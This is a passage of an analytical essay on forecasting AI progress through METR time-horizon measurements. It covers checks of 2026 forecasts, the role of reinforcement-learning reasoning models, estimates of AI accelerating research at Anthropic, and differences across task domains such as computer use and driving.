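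The same proportional increase in human time may also not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

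Leading models passed through that easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from the units. The later growth can't come from the units, because it all happened above the easy stretch. The horizon rose from about two hours for o3 in April 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, doubling every 3.8 months.

### Checking the forecasts for 2026

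Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised tasks. The table projects the horizon forward from that point using each of METR's three January doubling times.

| Doubling time | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 7 hours | 14 hours | 22 hours |
| 131 days | 8 hours | 24 hours | 45 hours |
| 89 days | 10 hours | 48 hours | 122 hours |
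| Measured | About 12 hours | About a working week | |

All three forecasts were too low for Opus 4.6, but only slightly given the uncertainty in the measurement. For GPT-6 Astra, the steepest trend was about 20% too high, assuming a 40-hour working week, while the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of nearly three. The S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues did worst. Its turning point was in June 2025, when the best models had horizons of around two hours, which implied that horizons would level off at around four hours.

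The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from a newer suite of longer, more open-ended tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. METR's earlier change of suite changed some horizons by half, so the comparison with Opus 4.5 is approximate, but an error of that size wouldn't make the results fit the seven-month trend.

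On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that AI agents would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. She gave a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* explains that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she raised her estimate because the trend might have become steeper. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra now thought the year would end above 100.

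GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week was already at the upper end of Cotra's original range with almost four months left in the year. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 86 hours by the end of the year, 3.6 times her median forecast of 24 hours. At the same rate, a model would have reached 24 hours in mid-June, so her forecast was about six months late despite being made less than a year ahead. She had identified the risk of a steeper trend but gave it too little weight. On the original tasks, the trend since 2024 already implied about 60 hours.

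Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that a longer history improves a forecast, but it assumes that the underlying rate hasn't changed. Here the rate had changed, and the extra years made the forecast worse. A forecaster in 2024 would have had very few models from which to tell whether the rate had changed.

### Too few long tasks

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the latest rate. METR needs many tasks that are too hard for a model to locate the point where the model succeeds half the time. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. The whole suite had 31 tasks that long, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

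Suppose, to simplify, that the estimate rested on ten tasks of 16 hours each, with β fixed at 0.6.

| Tasks completed | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 26 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 43 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 79 hours |

Three more successes multiply the horizon by five. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. Anyone forecasting a 100-hour horizon therefore also had to predict that someone would build a test that could measure it.

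Longer tasks are also harder to define. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since people could divide them up. Cotra points out that most software projects lasting months can also be divided, at least partly. If agents can do this themselves, a model that handles two-week tasks might make progress on much larger projects, and its time horizon could rise very steeply without a comparable gain in ability. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

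### Whether RL changed the slope

The steeper trend roughly coincides with the arrival of RL-trained reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the connection on four measures: METR's time horizon, a general capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. One curve could bend at a breakpoint chosen from the data, and another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Epoch AI took logarithms of the time horizons before fitting, so a straight line for that measure means steady exponential growth. It compared the curves in a series of hindcasts, mainly by their errors up to six months ahead.

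On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. Companies had also begun releasing models more often, which alone can make progress look faster, but the result held when Epoch AI interpolated between releases.

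WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training hadn't focused on. The lack of acceleration is what we would expect if RL had caused the speed-up elsewhere, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in its slope could easily have gone unnoticed.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that GPT-5.5 has a horizon of only about three minutes, on 43 sets of questions, when it must answer without writing out any reasoning. Horizons measured this way have doubled about once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, but the slow growth suggests that much of the recent gain depends on the reasoning that RL trains.

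Epoch AI doesn't attribute the change to RL alone. Within a few months, companies used more RL, let models think for longer and used more computing power on each answer. RL teaches a model to use the extra thinking time, so the effects of the three are hard to separate even in principle. The success of Epoch AI's second line in the test is evidence that the slope changed. But no one could have fitted that line before reasoning models existed, so its success is little help in predicting the next change.

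Higher spending may also explain why the slope steepened in 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. Revenue pays for chips and staff. But better models also bring in more revenue, and the slope steepened before revenue grew fastest.

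*How to game the METR plot* argues that companies were training on the same kinds of tasks that METR uses. In the range of task lengths that mattered most for 2025 models, the suite had only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and OpenAI had openly targeted both skills. This training could exaggerate the companies' general progress even if they weren't trying to improve their METR results. The argument is largely compatible with the RL explanation, but it suggests that RL's gains were concentrated in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and supply a reward.

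METR's November update included work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that performance was low, but METR would have to repeat the tests on later models to show whether improvement is slow.

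RL and the longer thinking it made useful probably account for much of the change in slope. Ord had expected the gains to slow once RL made up a large share of training costs. The time horizon had shown no slowdown by autumn 2026, although the companies may have been paying much more to keep it rising.

### AI that speeds up AI research

By 2026, AI systems were helping to build their successors, which was another possible cause of acceleration and the one Kurzweil's law depends on. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The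 earlier period already included the first reasoning models, so this was a further acceleration.

Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that training compute hadn't grown fast enough to explain the change.

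Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public part of the data could also be read as showing a single jump produced by Anthropic's larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone could have defended that view from the released models alone, but not after seeing the unreleased ones in METR's chart. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The difference matters for forecasting because extending a slope 1.9 times the old one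 assumes that the gain from a larger model will recur every year, while a forecast based on a single jump includes it only once.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If compute doesn't speed up, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total, and Cotra takes two to three times as a plausible range. Finding better methods needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that figure:

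2² = 4 to 3² = 9.

Each new idea is also harder to find than the last, so her final estimate is about tenfold. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Her estimate depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour had a weight of one third, the exponent would be three and the range would be 8 to 27.

Controlled measurements are only beginning. In a pilot, METR randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and had them speed up a training program (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much faster either makes a researcher than working without AI. Repeating it with each new model would give a useful series of measurements.

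Company data suggest that agents' time horizons are much shorter on everyday research than METR's trend implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on that trend with records of how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a separate test in which none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

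Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend predicts. If so, the trend overstates both what agents can do at work and how fast they are improving. But staff may have changed which tasks they gave agents during those months, so the growth rate is uncertain. Some of the gap between the two horizons may also come from comparing METR's newcomers with OpenAI's researchers, who know their projects.

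### Driving, computer use and other work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimates time horizons for other kinds of task, mostly from published test scores.

| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
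| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | |

METR found no kind of task on which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Video tasks were unsuitable for this comparison because questions about longer videos aren't much harder. A model may have to combine two or three scenes whether the video lasts a minute or an hour.

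Computer use and driving lag behind software in different ways. The time horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter than for software, but if both keep doubling every four months, computer use will stay about two years behind. Some of that lag may come from inaccurate mouse clicks, to which 75% of failures on one computer-use test were attributed. Driving keeps falling further behind because its horizon doubles more slowly. Over five years, a measure that doubles every three months grows about a million-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

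These differences count against using one rate for AI as a whole. A forecaster who took the software trend and added a delay could predict computer use quite well and driving very badly. Kurzweil's general argument allows technologies to progress at different speeds, so a forecaster can't get the rate for a particular task from his law and has to measure it.

METR's sample probably makes progress look more uniform than it is. Apart from driving, all the evidence came from benchmarks, which are easy to run and score and therefore easy to improve on with RL. Many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts. The sample also contained nothing on management or nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It included hardly any tasks on which models were still very weak, so it can't be used to tell whether weak areas tend to catch up. When a job needs several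 skills, the date of full automation depends on the skill that models take longest to learn, which may be one that nobody has started to measure.
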